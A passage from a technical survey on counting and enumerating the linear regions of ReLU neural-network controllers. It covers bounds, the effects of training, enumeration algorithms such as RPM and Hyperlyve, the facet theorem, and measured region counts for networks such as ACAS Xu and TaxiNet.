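The formula is an upper bound with an unspecified constant raised to the power n. Doubling T·B from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound by 16 at n = 4 and by 256 at n = 8. The formula shows how the count grows with N, but an engineer cannot use it to guarantee the size of a particular conversion.

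The size of the box in which regions are counted matters just as much. Hanin and Rolnick prove that doubling all the biases in a network stretches the pattern of regions by a factor of two. The total number of regions stays the same, but a fixed box around the origin then contains only the part of the pattern that was in a box half as wide.

The most important gap for controllers is that the theorem's bound may not be useful for trained weights. The theorem allows weights that depend on one another, so it does not exclude trained ones. But its bound is useful only while G and D stay moderate, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that training may not keep them moderate. A training method that made some neurons very steep could in principle produce many more regions, and experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

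### Counts before and after training

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of several shapes to recognise handwritten digits and counted regions along lines and planes through the 784-dimensional input space. Before training, the count along a line was very close to N for every shape, and the count on a plane was close to N²/2. During training, both counts dipped slightly and then recovered, staying close to their starting values throughout.

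They then tried to increase the number of regions. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in the plane with random yes-or-no labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising each point. The estimate for N = 96 and n = 2 is 4,608 regions, and the networks started near that number. Training raised the count by only a small factor, though by more when there was more to memorise. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights did not produce a large increase either.

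Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, ran a similar test on the same architecture and listed every region in the box from −1 to 1 in each input. Their networks started with about 1,150 regions, a quarter of the whole-plane estimate. After 50,000 passes through the data, the counts depended strongly on the number of random points:

| Random points to memorise | Regions at the start | Regions after training |
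|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The largest increase is less than fourfold, and the product bound for this network is about 1.5×10^8. With 10,000 points the network lost almost all its regions and failed to separate the two labels. Similarly, the count in Hanin and Rolnick's experiment rose except in the hardest memorisation task, which the network essentially failed to learn. A very low count can therefore be a sign of failed training.

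Qi and colleagues report averages over five runs, but the runs' region counts differ by only a few at the start of training. Five independent draws of the initial weights should give counts that differ by much more, so the runs probably began from almost the same network. The counts are therefore better evidence of how training changed that network than of how much networks vary.

They also trained networks with three inputs for 100 passes. Networks with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 12,657 regions and ended with 6,163 to 12,209, depending on the number of points. Those with three layers of 16 started with 868 and ended with 608 to 1,281.

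Random labels are an artificial task, and a controller usually has to learn something smoother. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) trained networks with five layers of 25 neurons on a task closer to this, reproducing a smooth two-variable surface with several hills and valleys. They counted the regions over the whole training area. The average over five networks was 6,717, against an estimate of 7,812. With a small penalty on the size of the weights during training, the average was 8,560. The product bound for these networks is 3.7×10^12.

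Plate and colleagues also made smaller versions with 20 neurons per layer, for which the estimate N²/2 is 5,000 regions. They trained some from scratch to imitate the larger networks and made others by deleting neurons and briefly retraining. The four average region counts, with and without the penalty, ranged from 4,232 to 5,422. For two inputs and smooth targets, N²/2 is thus accurate to within about 16 percent, even for trained networks with five layers.

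Training networks on functions with a known number of pieces gives another kind of evidence. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three layers of up to 64 neurons each on one-input functions with 4 to 32 straight pieces. By the worst-case bound, five neurons could be enough for 16 pieces, but the smallest network that came within their error limit had 144. No network learned the functions with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons. Weights that fit these functions with fewer neurons may exist, but ordinary training did not find them.

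### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Many neural controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error to collect more reward. The controller's own actions determine which states it sees, so the results could differ from those of fitting a fixed data set. Training might pack regions densely around the states the controller visits most, to give it finer control there.

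Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks of 18 shapes, with one to four layers and 32 to 192 neurons in total, on four simulated walking and swimming tasks. They trained each shape five times, for two million time steps each, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They joined the successive states of a run by straight segments and computed exactly how often the path crossed from one region into another.

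The number of crossings along a fixed path taken from the finished controller rose by about 50% during training. The number of crossings per unit of path length, divided by N, agreed to within about 30% across all the shapes and was slightly higher for deeper networks. The number of crossings thus depends mainly on N. The density of crossings fell along the path that the controller followed at each stage of training, because the controller learned to travel further and the length of its path grew faster than the number of crossings.

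Off the controller's path, the number of crossings on straight lines through the origin stayed roughly constant throughout training, and the density along paths produced by random actions fell slightly. Cohan and colleagues conclude that the controllers improve mainly by adjusting the laws in their regions, and much less by adding regions where they operate.

Cohan and colleagues found a similar gradual increase in region density on a lunar landing task, which has no repeating gait. With a second algorithm, SAC, density started high, fell quickly, and then rose as it did with PPO. Networks trained to copy a finished controller's actions did not show the general increase and had far fewer crossings. The training method therefore has some influence on a controller's regions, though Cohan and colleagues suspect that differences in the starting weights explain part of the effect.

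These counts are all along lines and paths, but a conversion has to cover a whole box. If training raised the density of regions by 50% in every direction, the count in a box would rise by a factor of 1.5^n for n state variables, which is about 5 for four variables and 26 for eight. The stable counts on random lines suggest that the real increase is smaller and mostly confined to the area near the controller's path. Checking this directly would require listing all the regions, which is infeasible for most of these tasks. For a simulated cheetah with 17 state variables and a network of 192 neurons, the estimated number of regions is on the order of 10^24.

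### Fifty random neurons, arranged two ways

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, listed every region of 1,100 random networks. Among those with 50 hidden neurons, the highest count was 1,852 for five layers of ten neurons and 228 for ten layers of five. Adding layers to narrow networks did little to increase the count. Among all the networks with more than five layers of five neurons, the largest count was 446, from one with seven layers.

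These numbers do not establish that width matters more than depth, because Preto and Finger always gave a network as many inputs as it had neurons per layer. Going from layers of five to layers of ten therefore doubled both n and w while halving L, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The estimate N^n/n! predicts a large difference from n alone, since for 50 neurons it is about 2.6×10^6 with five inputs and more than 10^10 with ten.

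Both observed counts are far below those estimates, probably partly because Preto and Finger counted regions only in the box of inputs between 0 and 1. They also drew the weights from values between −1 and 2, so positive weights were more common than negative ones. Since the inputs are never negative, many neurons then stay on throughout the box and contribute no boundary. Clipping the output to lie between 0 and 1 has the opposite effect, because it can split one region into as many as three. The experiment illustrates that the factor for box and weight scale can outweigh the architecture. It gives little evidence about the relative importance of w and L, and it used untrained weights.

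### Which matters most for an ordinary network?

The estimate N^n/n! depends on w and L only through their product, and n is the exponent. The table starts from two layers of 64 neurons and four state variables, changes one number at a time, and shows how each change affects the estimate and the product bound.

| Change | Estimate N^n/n! | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| Five state variables instead of four | × 26 | × 150 |
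| Layers of 128 instead of 64 | × 16 | × 263 |
| Three layers instead of two | × 5 | × 679,121 |
| Four layers instead of two | × 16 | × 4.6×10^11 |

In the worst case, depth affects the number of regions more than any other factor. For an ordinary network, doubling the number of layers has the same effect as doubling their width, because both double the number of neurons, N.

State dimension n matters most because it determines how fast the number of regions grows with the number of neurons N. Doubling N multiplies the estimate by 2^n. By the formula R(N, n), a network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons should have about 500,000 regions, while one with eight inputs and only 32 neurons should have about 15 million. An engineer can offset one or two extra state variables by choosing a smaller network, but not many more, since the controller still needs enough neurons to do its job.

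The number of regions grows more slowly with n in a small box, because each new variable also multiplies the estimate by T·B. Before training, Qi and colleagues' networks with three layers of 32 neurons had 11 times as many regions with three inputs as with two, where the estimate predicts a factor of 32. In the same experiments, doubling the width from 16 to 32 with three inputs multiplied the count before training by about 15, where the estimate predicts 8. The exponent n is thus a good guide to the general trend, but the count for a particular controller can differ from the estimate by a factor of ten or more, in either direction.

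## What does it cost to list every region?

The time to list a network's regions is the number of regions multiplied by the average time per region. The last two sections covered the number of regions. The time per region also varies widely, from about 0.2 milliseconds to more than a second in the experiments below. It depends on the listing procedure, the size of the network, the number of state variables n and the computer.

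Solving one LP for each of the 2^N activation patterns would take far too long, so a practical procedure has to skip nearly all the patterns that cannot occur.

### Splitting the space neuron by neuron

Robinson and colleagues start with the whole state space as a single region and add the first-layer neurons one at a time. For each current region, they solve an LP to check whether the new neuron's hyperplane passes through it. If it does, they split the region in two, and each part keeps the region's inequalities and gains one for its side of the hyperplane.

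After the last neuron in the layer, the procedure picks a point inside each region and checks which neurons are on at that point. This gives the affine formulas for the next layer's sums, and the procedure then splits each region again in the same way. Chang and colleagues build their pruned decision tree with the same kind of procedure, keeping each split as a test.

The three-neuron network from the first section needs seven checks: one for the first neuron, two for the second and four for the third.

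Robinson and colleagues store the splits in a tree to save time. A hyperplane that misses a region also misses every piece of it, so finding one miss near the root can make thousands of later checks unnecessary. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, describe another way to save time, which they credit to Miroslav Rada and Michal Černý. The procedure stores one interior point for each region. That point lies on one side of the new hyperplane, so that side is not empty and only the other side needs an LP.

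With this saving, the number of LPs is at most N times the number of regions. Every piece at any stage contains at least one final region, so every branch of the tree ends in a final region, and the path to each one has at most N checks. A network with 300 neurons and 40,000 regions needs at most 12 million LPs, although it has about 10^90 possible patterns.

Experiments by Robinson and colleagues support this. The time to split a space with a set of hyperplanes was roughly proportional to the number of regions. Adding inputs made each LP larger but had almost no effect on the time per region, so they concluded that the number of LPs matters much more than their size. Their largest network had four inputs or fewer and 31,835 regions. A six-core desktop computer converted it in about a minute, or roughly 500 regions per second.

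Splitting gives each region a long list of inequalities, most of them redundant, and removing those takes more work. The basic version also keeps every region of one layer in memory while it processes the next. No region is final until the last layer, so if the computer runs out of time or memory before then, there is no usable result.

### Crossing from region to region

The Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) algorithm of Vincent and Schwager completes one region at a time and moves outwards from it:

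1. Pick a state in the box, run the network on it and record its activation pattern.
2. Write down the N inequalities and the affine control law that belong to the pattern.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. Those that remain are the region's facets.
4. For each facet, work out the pattern on the other side. If it is new, add it to a queue.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and go back to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

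The final list is complete because the regions fill the box without gaps, so a path across facets connects any two of them.

Step 3 uses the redundancy test from the first section, which takes up to one LP per inequality. A shortcut avoids many of these LPs by first solving 2n LPs to find the smallest box that contains the region. An inequality a·x ≤ b is redundant if it holds at the corner of this box where a·x is largest, because it then holds everywhere in the box. Vincent and Schwager found that the shortcut could identify as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities.

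Step 4 is usually simple because crossing a facet switches one neuron, but sometimes several neurons share a boundary. In the six-neuron example from the first section, two neurons switch together at x₁ = 0. If the algorithm switched only one of them, it could get a pattern that occurs only on the boundary. Vincent and Schwager prove that the only neurons that may need to switch are those whose boundary coincides with the facet and those whose sum is zero throughout the region.

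Coincidences like these almost never happen with random weights, but they can in control. Yarbrough and colleagues train networks as Lyapunov functions and make all the first-layer hyperplanes pass through the resting point. They report that RPM gave incorrect results on two such networks.

RPM can write finished regions to disk and keep only their activation patterns in memory, at one bit per neuron. It needs the patterns to recognize a region when it reaches it again from another side. The seven regions of the three-neuron example have 18 facets in total, counting each shared facet twice. RPM checks across all 18, and only six of these checks find a new region.

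Reverse search, an older method for hyperplanes, needs no such list. As Drammis and colleagues describe it, a fixed rule gives every region except the starting one a single parent among its neighbours, and the search enters a region only from its parent. It therefore finds every region exactly once.

Because every region that RPM finds is final, it can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue collision warnings for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and six layers of 50 neurons. They checked whether networks obey the rule that they never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. On two networks that break this rule, RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while an exact method that works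 layer by layer needed 5 to 7 seconds. On two networks that obey it, RPM had to search the whole input set and took about twice as long as the other method.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, use a similar search that solves one LP for every neuron in every region and also records which regions are neighbours. The speed comparison below includes their program, Relucent.

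### Searching separate parts at the same time

A search like RPM's is hard to divide among many processor cores, because any core might reach a region that another has already found. All the cores would have to check and update one shared list. Yarbrough and colleagues' program Hyperlyve avoids this by crossing facets one layer at a time.

It starts by finding the regions of the first layer alone. A new search then starts inside each region, crosses only the second layer's boundaries and stops at the sides of the region, and the same happens in every later layer. Each final region lies inside exactly one region from each earlier layer. Searches inside different regions therefore never find the same smaller region, and each needs only its own short list of visited patterns. Each search adds a region to a pool as soon as it finds one, and any idle core can start on the next layer inside that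 region.

Hyperlyve also replaces most of the LPs. When it crosses a facet, one small LP finds the centre of the largest ball that fits on the other side. If the ball's radius is practically zero, there is no region there. Otherwise, a single geometric calculation finds all the facets. Measured from the ball's centre, each inequality has the form a·x ≤ b with b positive, and Hyperlyve represents it by the point a/b. An inequality defines a facet exactly when its point is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, which the program QHull computes. Each flat side of the hull corresponds to a corner of the region, so the calculation also gives the region's corners. Yarbrough and colleagues use these to check that their Lyapunov function is positive.

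Hyperlyve rebuilds regions it already has. Even if the later layers do not cut a first-layer region, the program constructs it again in every layer, up to L times in all.

Drammis and colleagues had already used parallel computing to list the regions of networks with two layers of 11 neurons about 100 times faster with 99 workers than with one. Their program creates one task for each first-layer pattern, and the workers complete the tasks by splitting the later layers neuron by neuron. The running time grew in proportion to the number of regions, which exceeded 100 million for the largest networks. Adding two neurons to each layer increased both about tenfold.

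For a network with two layers of 15 neurons, task times varied widely, with a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 30 seconds. First-layer regions with more active neurons took longer because the second layer cut them into more pieces, the effect Serra and colleagues used to tighten the product bound. The workers therefore take a new task whenever they finish one, instead of receiving equal shares at the start. At 43 seconds each, this network's 32,768 tasks add up to about 390 hours of computing, or about four hours with 99 workers.

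These networks classified images, so they had many inputs (at least 196), and their first layers had at most 15 neurons. Nearly every first-layer pattern therefore occurs, and the program can try them all. In state-feedback controllers, only a tiny fraction of first-layer patterns can occur. Drammis and colleagues outlined a method for such networks but did not implement it.

Arturs Berzins's 2023 method, edge subdivision, works on the edges of regions. If a neuron is on at one end of an edge and off at the other, the neuron's boundary must cross that edge. Evaluating the network at the corners therefore shows which edges to cut, and a graphics processor can do this for many edges at once. Yarbrough and colleagues point out that the method returns the corners of each region, whereas their stability checks need the inequalities that define the region.

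### A region has at most 2n facets on average

All these procedures start from as many as N inequalities per region, but few of them are facets. Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of facets per region is at most 2n, whatever the width and depth of the network. For a controller with four state variables, the average is at most eight, even if the network has a thousand neurons. The theorem holds except in special cases, such as more than n boundaries meeting at a point, that random weights almost never produce.

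The proof removes one neuron and adds it back. Let r be the number of regions and f the number of facets, counting each shared facet once. Every facet belongs to two regions, so the average number of facets per region is 2f/r, and the theorem is equivalent to f ≤ n·r.

Suppose the network without the neuron has r′ regions and f′ facets. The neuron's boundary is a surface of n − 1 dimensions, possibly bent, and the other boundaries divide it into s pieces that meet along e edges. (For three state variables the pieces are polygons and the edges are line segments. For two, the pieces are segments and the "edges" are points.) Putting the surface back has two effects:

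- Each of its s pieces cuts one region in two, so r = r′ + s.
- The s pieces are new facets, and at each of the e edges the surface cuts an old facet in two, so f = f′ + s + e.

Now assume that the theorem already holds for fewer neurons and for fewer dimensions. Then f′ ≤ n·r′. The surface is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions with s regions and e facets, so e ≤ (n − 1)·s. Adding these up gives

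f ≤ n·r′ + s + (n − 1)·s = n·(r′ + s) = n·r.

The argument starts from a network with no neurons, which has one region and no facets.

In 1991, mathematicians proved the theorem for straight hyperplanes, which covers networks with one hidden layer. Gaines and Bi extended it to bent boundaries, which can cross themselves or fall into separate parts. They use the fact that, for almost all weights, each region, facet and edge has its own list of which neurons are on, off or exactly at zero.

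Their example has two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons' boundaries are three lines, which form seven regions with nine facets. Each facet borders two regions, so a region has 18/7, or about 2.6, facets on average. The second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed loop of six segments that passes through six of the regions. It adds six regions and 12 facets, for a total of 13 and 21. The average rises to 42/13, or about 3.2, which is below the limit of 4.

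In larger networks, the average comes close to the limit. Gaines and Bi trained networks with layers of 16 neurons and listed all their regions. With four inputs, the average was 7.3 for one layer and 7.85 for four layers, against a limit of 8. With five inputs, the averages were 9.0 and 9.8, against a limit of 10.

The theorem applies to regions over the whole state space. Inside a box, the average number of facets per region can be slightly higher, because the sides of the box also count as facets. For example, a plane can cut a cube into two pieces with seven sides each, one more than 2n = 6.

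### What the theorem makes cheap

A search across facets looks up at most 2n neighbours per region on average, so the number of lookups grows in proportion to the number of regions. The 2n limit also means that the list of regions takes much less space once the redundant inequalities are removed.

The largest network whose regions Yarbrough and colleagues listed has eight inputs, 512 neurons and 6.4 million regions. Each inequality consists of nine numbers (eight weights and a constant). At eight bytes per number, storing all 512 inequalities for every region would take about 235 gigabytes. Storing only the facets, at 16 per region, would take about 7 gigabytes. The activation patterns alone, which are all that RPM has to keep in memory, would take 0.4 gigabytes.

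Even with the theorem, a program still has to find which of as many as N inequalities are facets, and this step takes the longest. Some regions also have many more facets than the average. In the networks that Gaines and Bi trained on house prices, handwritten digits and photographs, the regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2n facets. If controllers behave the same way, the regions in which the system spends its time will take longer than average to compute and check.

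Gaines and Bi also show that the shortest path between any two regions crosses at most about (w + 1)^L facets, whatever the number of inputs, because a straight line through the state space cannot cross more boundaries than that. Real distances are much shorter. Two layers of 16 neurons made about 42,000 regions with four inputs and 269,000 with five, but the longest shortest path was only about 41 steps with four inputs and 43 with five. A breadth-first search from any region would therefore find all 269,000 regions in at most 43 or so rounds, averaging more than 6,000 regions per round. That is enough work to keep many cores busy, provided they can share the list of visited regions efficiently.

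### How the number of state variables affects each region

More state variables make each LP larger, but this matters little, as Robinson and colleagues found. The effect on convex hulls is potentially much greater. In the worst case, the hull calculation for m inequalities takes time proportional to m^⌊n/2⌋, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. In Hyperlyve, m is the number of neurons in the current layer plus the number of the parent region's facets. For 60 inequalities, the worst case is:

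| State variables (n) | ⌊n/2⌋ | 60^⌊n/2⌋ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 60 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | 3,600 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 | 216,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 4 | 12,960,000 |

Yarbrough and colleagues expect the usual amount of computation to be much lower, because most inequalities are far from the region and only about 2n of them form its sides. They still expect LPs with the bounding-box shortcut to become the better choice as n grows, but they don't say at what n.

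Any method that lists corners has the same problem. A cube in n dimensions has 2n facets but 2^n corners, and the average region is similar. Gaines and Bi also prove a version of their theorem for the lower-dimensional faces of regions, which implies that a network has no more corners than regions. At most 2^n regions meet at each corner, so a region has at most 2^n corners on average. With eight state variables, the average region has at most 16 facets and at most 256 corners. Storing a region as inequalities is therefore more compact than storing its corners, and the gap widens with every added state variable.

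### Regions per second

Yarbrough and colleagues timed RPM, Relucent and Hyperlyve on the same 64-core computer, with a limit of one hour per run. The speeds in the table are the number of regions divided by the running time. "Stopped" marks runs that did not finish within the hour.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 2 | 1,064 | stopped | stopped | 3,600 |
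| Shape of a toy rabbit | 3 | 48 | 320 | 440 | 6,000 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 114 | 33 | 5,000 |
| Aerospace control (Rejoin) | 8 | 512 | stopped | stopped | 6,800 |

On the ACAS Xu network, RPM took 350 seconds, Relucent 1,212 and Hyperlyve 8. Yarbrough and colleagues advertise a speed-up of more than 150 times over Relucent, but Hyperlyve was 44 times as fast as RPM.

Most of that gain seems to come from using 64 cores. Hyperlyve listed about 78 regions per second per core, fewer than the 114 per second that RPM would have listed if it ran on one core. (Vincent and Schwager ran RPM on a single core in their own ACAS Xu tests, but Yarbrough and colleagues don't say how many cores it used in theirs.) This comparison probably understates Hyperlyve's efficiency, because it took 4.6 seconds even on networks with fewer than 300 regions. If about 4.6 of the 8 seconds were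 fixed overhead, Hyperlyve would have listed about 180 regions per second per core in the remaining time, which is less than twice RPM's rate.

Relucent's speeds fit its method of solving one LP per neuron. It was faster than RPM on the network with 48 neurons and much slower on the one with 300. From the smaller network to the larger, its time per region rose by a factor of 13, although the number of neurons rose only by a factor of six. With more neurons, each region requires more LPs, and each LP has more inequalities.

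The number of inputs had no visible effect on Hyperlyve's speed. It was fastest on the network with eight inputs and slowest on the one with two, which is also the deepest, with seven layers. The worst case for convex hulls did not occur in these networks. The effects of n, width and depth cannot be separated using four networks that differ in so many ways, but the results show that eight inputs need not make a region slow to process.

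Vincent and Schwager themselves report a slower example. They joined three networks, which predict a taxiing aircraft's camera image, choose its steering and predict its motion, into a single network with two inputs. RPM took 44 hours to list the network's 93,298 regions, or about 1.7 seconds per region. They used an older computer and a free LP solver, which may account for some of the difference from 114 regions per second. But the slower network had two inputs and the faster one had five, so the number of inputs alone cannot explain the time per region.

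### Why the cost is hard to know in advance

An engineer who knew the number of regions beforehand could multiply it by the time per region to see whether a conversion is feasible. In general, there is no quick way to count the regions. Yarbrough and colleagues cite a proof by Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman that counting them is #P-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. This makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, which require deciding only whether a solution exists, not how many there are. For two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that even approximating the count is hard.

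A simple family of networks illustrates the difficulty. Each network is built from a set of points, some of them connected by lines. It has one input per point and, for each line, one neuron that computes the difference between the two inputs the line connects. The neuron's sign gives the line a direction, from the larger input to the smaller. These directions can never form a loop, because x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ is impossible, and every set of directions without a loop comes from some input. The number of regions is therefore the number of ways to direct the lines without creating a loop. For a triangle, two of the eight ways to direct the lines create a loop, so the network has six regions. For large sets of points and lines, this counting problem is known to be #P-complete.

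These networks differ from most controllers in two ways. They need one input per point, so the hard cases have many inputs, as in the NP-completeness proof for verification. Their hyperplanes also meet in a special pattern. If the weights are in general position, a network with one hidden layer has exactly R(w, n) regions in the whole space, so no search is necessary to count them. That formula does not extend to deeper networks or to the regions inside a given box, which engineers usually need to know.

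Verification is hard for the same reason. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else in a box, as a Lyapunov function must be. Deciding whether the property fails is therefore NP-complete. The check is easy if the corners of all the regions are already known. The network is affine in each region and takes its smallest value there at a corner, so evaluating it at every corner is enough.

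In practice, engineers have to estimate the number of regions. The formula N^n/n! from the previous section can be wrong by a factor of ten or more for a particular network, and Vincent and Schwager write that no method has been shown to estimate the number accurately without listing the regions. The remaining option is to start listing them and stop at a set limit. Gaines and Bi did this for a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons that predicts house prices, and stopped after 8 million regions. The formula gives 1.8×10^12 for a network of that size, but the search established only that there are more than 8 million.

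## How many regions do real control networks have?

Researchers have completed the search for ten networks from control systems, and the counts range from two to 6.4 million regions. Nine of the counts come from the two facet-crossing programs in the previous section, RPM (Vincent and Schwager) and Hyperlyve (Yarbrough and colleagues).

Only five of the ten networks are controllers. Four are dynamics models, which predict a machine's next state from its current state and sometimes an action. The tenth is a closed loop that combines a controller with a dynamics model. To predict further ahead, Vincent and Schwager feed a dynamics model's output into another copy of the model. A chain of T copies is a single ReLU network with T times as many layers and neurons, so they can list its regions as they would any other network's.

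| Network | Type | Inputs (n) | Hidden layers × width | Input box | Regions | Tool and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | Controller, probably with an image model | 2 | 4 × 256, 2 × 16, 1 × 8 | Not stated | 280,217 | Hyperlyve, 78 s |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Controller | 5 | 6 × 50 | Not stated | 39,835 | Hyperlyve, 8 s |
| LunarLander | Controller | 8 | 2 × 64 | Not stated | 734 | RPM, 3.8 s |
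| Rejoin | Controller | 8 | 2 × 256 | Not stated | 6,370,164 | Hyperlyve, 940 s |
| Power-grid voltage | Controller | 10 | Not stated | Range of the simulated voltages | 2 | NN2EQCDT, time not stated |
| Van der Pol oscillator, 1 step | Dynamics model | 2 | 2 × 20 | Not stated | 248 | RPM, time not stated |
| Van der Pol oscillator, 10 steps | Dynamics model | 2 | 20 × 20 | Not stated | 33,946 | RPM, 16 min |
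| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | Dynamics model | 2 | 50 × 12 | ±90°, ±90°/s | 2,781 | RPM, 87 s |
| Pendulum with a motor | Dynamics model | 3 | Not stated | ±180°, ±180°/s, ±5 N·m | 217 | RPM, time not stated |
| Taxiing aircraft | Closed loop | 2 | Not stated | ±5 m, ±15° | 93,298 | RPM, 44 h |

LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad, and Rejoin is an aerospace benchmark in which an aircraft must return to its formation. The van der Pol oscillator is a standard test system with two state variables. For the two chained models, Vincent and Schwager also computed which states lead where, so those times include more than listing regions.

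### Which network, and in which box?

The two taxiing entries are for different networks. TaxiNet uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line. An image contains far more than two numbers, so a version with two inputs probably includes a model that generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading. The order of the layers, four wide ones followed by three narrow ones, also suggests this. The closed loop of Vincent and Schwager uses an altered image model and outputs the aircraft's next position and heading.

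Yarbrough and colleagues do not state the input box for any of their four controllers, or which of the 45 ACAS Xu networks they converted. According to *UR4NNV* (2024), these networks come with ten safety properties, each with its own set of inputs. ACAS Xu therefore has no single number of regions.

The number of regions probably depends heavily on the choice of box. When Vincent and Schwager checked one of the ten properties on two networks that satisfy it, RPM searched the property's whole input set in 20 and 32 seconds on a laptop from 2013. On the much newer computer that Yarbrough and colleagues used, RPM took 350 seconds to find all 39,835 regions in their box. The property's input set therefore probably contains far fewer regions than that box. But Vincent and Schwager also write that a network with a few hundred neurons can have between 10^5 and 10^6 regions in a given input set.

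The power-grid controller is an example of a very small region count. Logemann and Veith (2024), in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to keep the voltage steady in a simulated medium-voltage grid. It reads the voltage at ten points and sets the active and reactive power of one solar installation. They converted it with their program NN2EQCDT, which builds a pruned decision tree layer by layer. They limited the inputs to the box that contains the simulated voltages, which stayed between about 1.03 and 1.11 times the nominal value.

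Inside this narrow box the network has two regions, and almost all simulated states fall into one of them, so in practice each of its two outputs is a single weighted sum of ten voltages, which the controller then squashes and clips to a permitted range. The conversion succeeded with ten inputs, but it covers only conditions close to those simulated.

Logemann and Veith also converted a controller for the continuous-action version of Mountain Car. They limited the position to between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity to ±0.07, which are the benchmark's own limits, but they do not report the number of regions.

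### Tree sizes for Mountain Car and the cart and pole

Chang and colleagues converted controllers for Mountain Car, which has two inputs, and for the cart and pole, which has four. They did not restrict the states to a box, so their trees cover the whole state space. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds. They show the tree sizes in a chart and write out only one, the three leaves of the tree for the one-neuron network from the first section.

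One of the cart-pole controllers has a single hidden layer of eight neurons, each of which defines a hyperplane in the four-dimensional state space. Eight hyperplanes in general position cut that space into exactly 163 regions. The controller chooses between two actions, so each region produces one or two leaves. The tree should therefore have between 163 and 326 leaves, unless training left the hyperplanes in some special arrangement.

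There is no such formula for the deeper controllers, but R(N, n), the better estimate for small networks, is a rough guide. It gives about 2,500 regions for the cart-pole controller with two layers of eight neurons and about 2,100 for the Mountain Car controller with two layers of 32. The trees may have somewhat more leaves than regions, because comparing outputs can split a region further.

Chang and colleagues found that the cart-pole trees grew faster with network size than the Mountain Car trees, and they attribute this to the number of inputs. The formula is consistent with that explanation, since adding a second layer of eight neurons to a first layer of the same size multiplies R(N, n) by about 15 with cart-pole's four inputs, but by less than four with Mountain Car's two.

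### The counts beside the estimate

Seven of the ten networks have a known number of neurons and enough of them for N^n/n! to be a sensible estimate. The last column of the next table gives the smallest number of hyperplanes that could create the observed number of regions, calculated from R(w, n).

| Network | n | Neurons (N) | Regions | Estimate N^n/n! | Estimate ÷ count | Fewest hyperplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
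| Van der Pol, 1 step | 2 | 40 | 248 | 800 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Van der Pol, 10 steps | 2 | 400 | 33,946 | 80,000 | 2.4 | 261 |
| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | 2 | 600 | 2,781 | 180,000 | 65 | 75 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 5.7×10^5 | 2.0 | 749 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 2.0×10^10 | 5.1×10^5 | 23 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 1.8×10^12 | 2.4×10^9 | 10 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 1.2×10^17 | 1.8×10^10 | 29 |

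With two inputs, the estimate is usually good. It is twice the true count for TaxiNet, although that network has seven hidden layers and a product bound of about 8×10^23. It also predicts well how the region count grows when ten copies of the van der Pol model form a chain. The chain has ten times as many neurons, so the estimate rises by a factor of 100, while the true count rises by a factor of 137.

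The chained pendulum model is the exception, with 65 times fewer regions than the estimate, probably because of friction. The pendulum loses energy, so the states in the box move closer together with every step. Later copies of the model then receive inputs from a smaller and smaller area, which few of their neurons' boundaries cross. Vincent and Schwager found that after 50 steps every state in the box ends up in a smaller part of it, which is consistent with this explanation.

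The estimate is useless as a prediction for controllers with five or more inputs. It is about 500,000 times too high for ACAS Xu and billions of times too high for the two controllers with eight inputs.

Yarbrough and colleagues also counted regions in some networks that are not controllers, which fill part of the gap between two inputs and five. Two of them have three inputs and 48 neurons, so the estimate for each is 18,432 regions. One, which represents the shape of a toy rabbit, has 31,168, and the other, a Lyapunov function, has 8,222. Another Lyapunov function, for a robot arm with four state variables, has three layers of 14 neurons and 3,010 regions in a box of ±π/8 in every variable. The estimate is about 130,000, which is 43 times too high.

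### Why is the gap so wide with more inputs?

Much of the gap must come from counting regions only inside boxes. Over the whole state space, the first layer of the LunarLander network alone should make about 5.1 billion regions, and the second layer can split these but not merge them. The box with 734 regions must therefore contain a tiny fraction of the total.

The same argument gives at least 2.4 million regions for the ACAS Xu network and at least 4.2×10^14 for Rejoin. The argument would fail only if the first-layer hyperplanes were in a special arrangement, for example because training had set many weights to exactly zero.

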